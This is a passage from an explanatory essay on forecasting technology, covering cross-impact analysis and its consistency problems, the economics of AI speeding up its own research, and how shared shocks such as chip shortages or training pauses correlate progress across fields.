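Gordon's own example contains this mistake. The first event has a probability of 25%, rising to 60% if the second happens. The second has a probability of 40%, rising to 50% if the first happens. Both conditional probabilities are within the limits, but the first implies a 24% chance that both events happen (60% of 40%), while the second implies a 12.5% chance (50% of 25%).

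The next step of the method might not reveal the conflict either. A computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the others, and continues until it has decided every event. It repeats this process many times and counts how often each event occurred. With only these two events, the counts would match the original 25% and 40%, so the conflict would not show. But a project that needs both events depends on how often they happen together, which would be 24% of the time when the computer started with the second event and 12.5% when it started with the first.

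Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, instead ask experts how many times more likely one event becomes if another happens. In the mouse example, B raises the chance of A from 50% to 70%, and A raises the chance of B from 60% to 84%. Both chances are multiplied by 1.4. The two multipliers must always be equal, so one answer per pair is enough and this particular contradiction can't occur. Experts' answers can still conflict in other ways, so the method searches for probabilities that fit the answers as a whole.

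### Whether cross-impact analysis works

The method depends on the assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones, which Gordon concedes is "unproved". He recommends the method mainly because it makes experts think about causes and notice when their views are inconsistent.

*Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* starts from the observation that experts' initial probabilities generally need revising before the whole set is coherent. Roponen and Salo likewise note that it is hard for any expert to give fully consistent estimates. Coherence is only a minimum requirement, since consistent estimates can still be wrong.

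The number of judgements also grows quickly, from 90 for ten events to 1,560 for 40, and Gordon suggests that making them all is tedious. The method also covers only pairs of events. If three developments each have a 50% chance of happening and every pair is independent, the chance that all three happen can still be anything from 0 to 25%, depending on how they interact as a group. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, calculated limits of this kind for several events at once and suggested that these limits could replace the random simulations.

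Roponen and Salo applied their version of cross-impact analysis to 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. They report that it helped people explore possible futures, which is useful but doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare many cross-impact forecasts with what later happened and with simpler forecasts by the same experts. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a general review of forecasting methods, found strong evidence that some tools work but described much of the literature as immature.

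For AI and neuroscience, the pairwise questions are probably most useful for checking whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent. If a forecaster gives emulation a 40% chance by 2060, and a 90% chance if general AI arrives by 2045, then their chance of general AI by 2045 can't be more than 40/90, or about 44%. A forecaster who puts that chance at 70% has to change one of the three numbers.

### When AI does the research

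All these methods take the links between technologies as given, usually based on past experience. That experience could mislead forecasters if AI starts to do much of the research itself, because several fields might then speed up together for a reason that barely existed when the earlier data were collected.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine how close AI research is to speeding itself up. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In simplified form, this happens if

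r × u × k > 1

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. The variable u is the fraction by which research effort grows when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is how many points the index gains from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set k at 6.5, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. The condition then becomes u > 1/6.5, which means each point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

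Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives an estimate for u of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is below the 15% threshold, so on these figures acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

A loop below the threshold can still amplify progress. At 9%, one extra point on the index would eventually lead to about 0.56 of a further point, and repeated rounds would bring the total gain to more than double the original. AI can also speed up other fields without passing the threshold.

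The comparison between 9% and 15% is much less reliable than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve faster for the same growth in research effort, r is higher and the threshold is lower:

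| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Threshold for u |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates at all three rates. At the highest rate, the 9% figure would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance.

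Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude models beat human researchers 50% of the time in 2025, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. They also cite August 2025 forecasts of whether growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%.

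### Which fields would speed up together

Automated research would probably help some fields far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in narrow abilities where a computer can check the results quickly, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Work that depends on slow or messy feedback could lag well behind. Forecasts for different kinds of software should therefore become more correlated with one another, while forecasts for AI and experimental neuroscience could become less so.

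Even AI research could speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt. If training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, Amdahl's law means the total needed can't fall below half its original level.

Delays also weaken the link. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting improvement in research, and allows for part of the gain being lost during development. A better model may take months to reach researchers, who then need time to change how they work, so two fields that gain from the same model could speed up years apart.

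### Shocks that slow everything down

If a shared cause of progress fails, several fields can slow together. A shortage of advanced chips, for example, would slow progress in language models, image recognition and brain simulations, since all run on the same kind of hardware. Data centres are vulnerable too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

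Companies can also pause AI training on purpose. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. Because one model now handles programming, mathematics and images, such a pause delays progress in all three. It doesn't directly delay other companies or connectomics microscopy unless governments or competitors decide to pause as well.

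Past data can badly underestimate such shocks. While computing improved steadily, departures from a field's trend came mostly from its own luck. Suppose those departures have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year from a field's own causes and 3 from computing. The correlation between two fields is then

3² / (3² + 10²) = 0.08

If computing becomes erratic, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation rises to 100/200, or 0.5, even though the fields depend on computing as much as before. For the three developments with even odds, the chance that all arrive rises from about 14% to 25%. Even a careful measurement of 0.08 from twenty years of records would then be too low.

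One way to avoid this problem is to name the possible shocks and estimate the probability of each. In the example below, a forecaster assigns 25% to a future in which AI automates much research and 25% to one in which chips run short or governments halt training.

| | Automated research | Business as usual | Shortage or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of each development | 80% | 50% | 20% |
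| Chance of all three | 51% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

Each development still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is 19% and the chance of at least one is 81%. If the third development is a scanning technology that has a 50% chance in every future, because neither AI nor chips affect it much, the chance of all three is 15%.

With this table, the forecaster doesn't have to choose a single correlation and can easily revise the odds. If chips ran short next year, the forecaster would use the last column and cut the chance of all three from 19% to 0.8%. The main weakness is the choice of columns, because a shock that nobody thought of affects this table in the same way that an overlooked prerequisite affects Sandberg's model.
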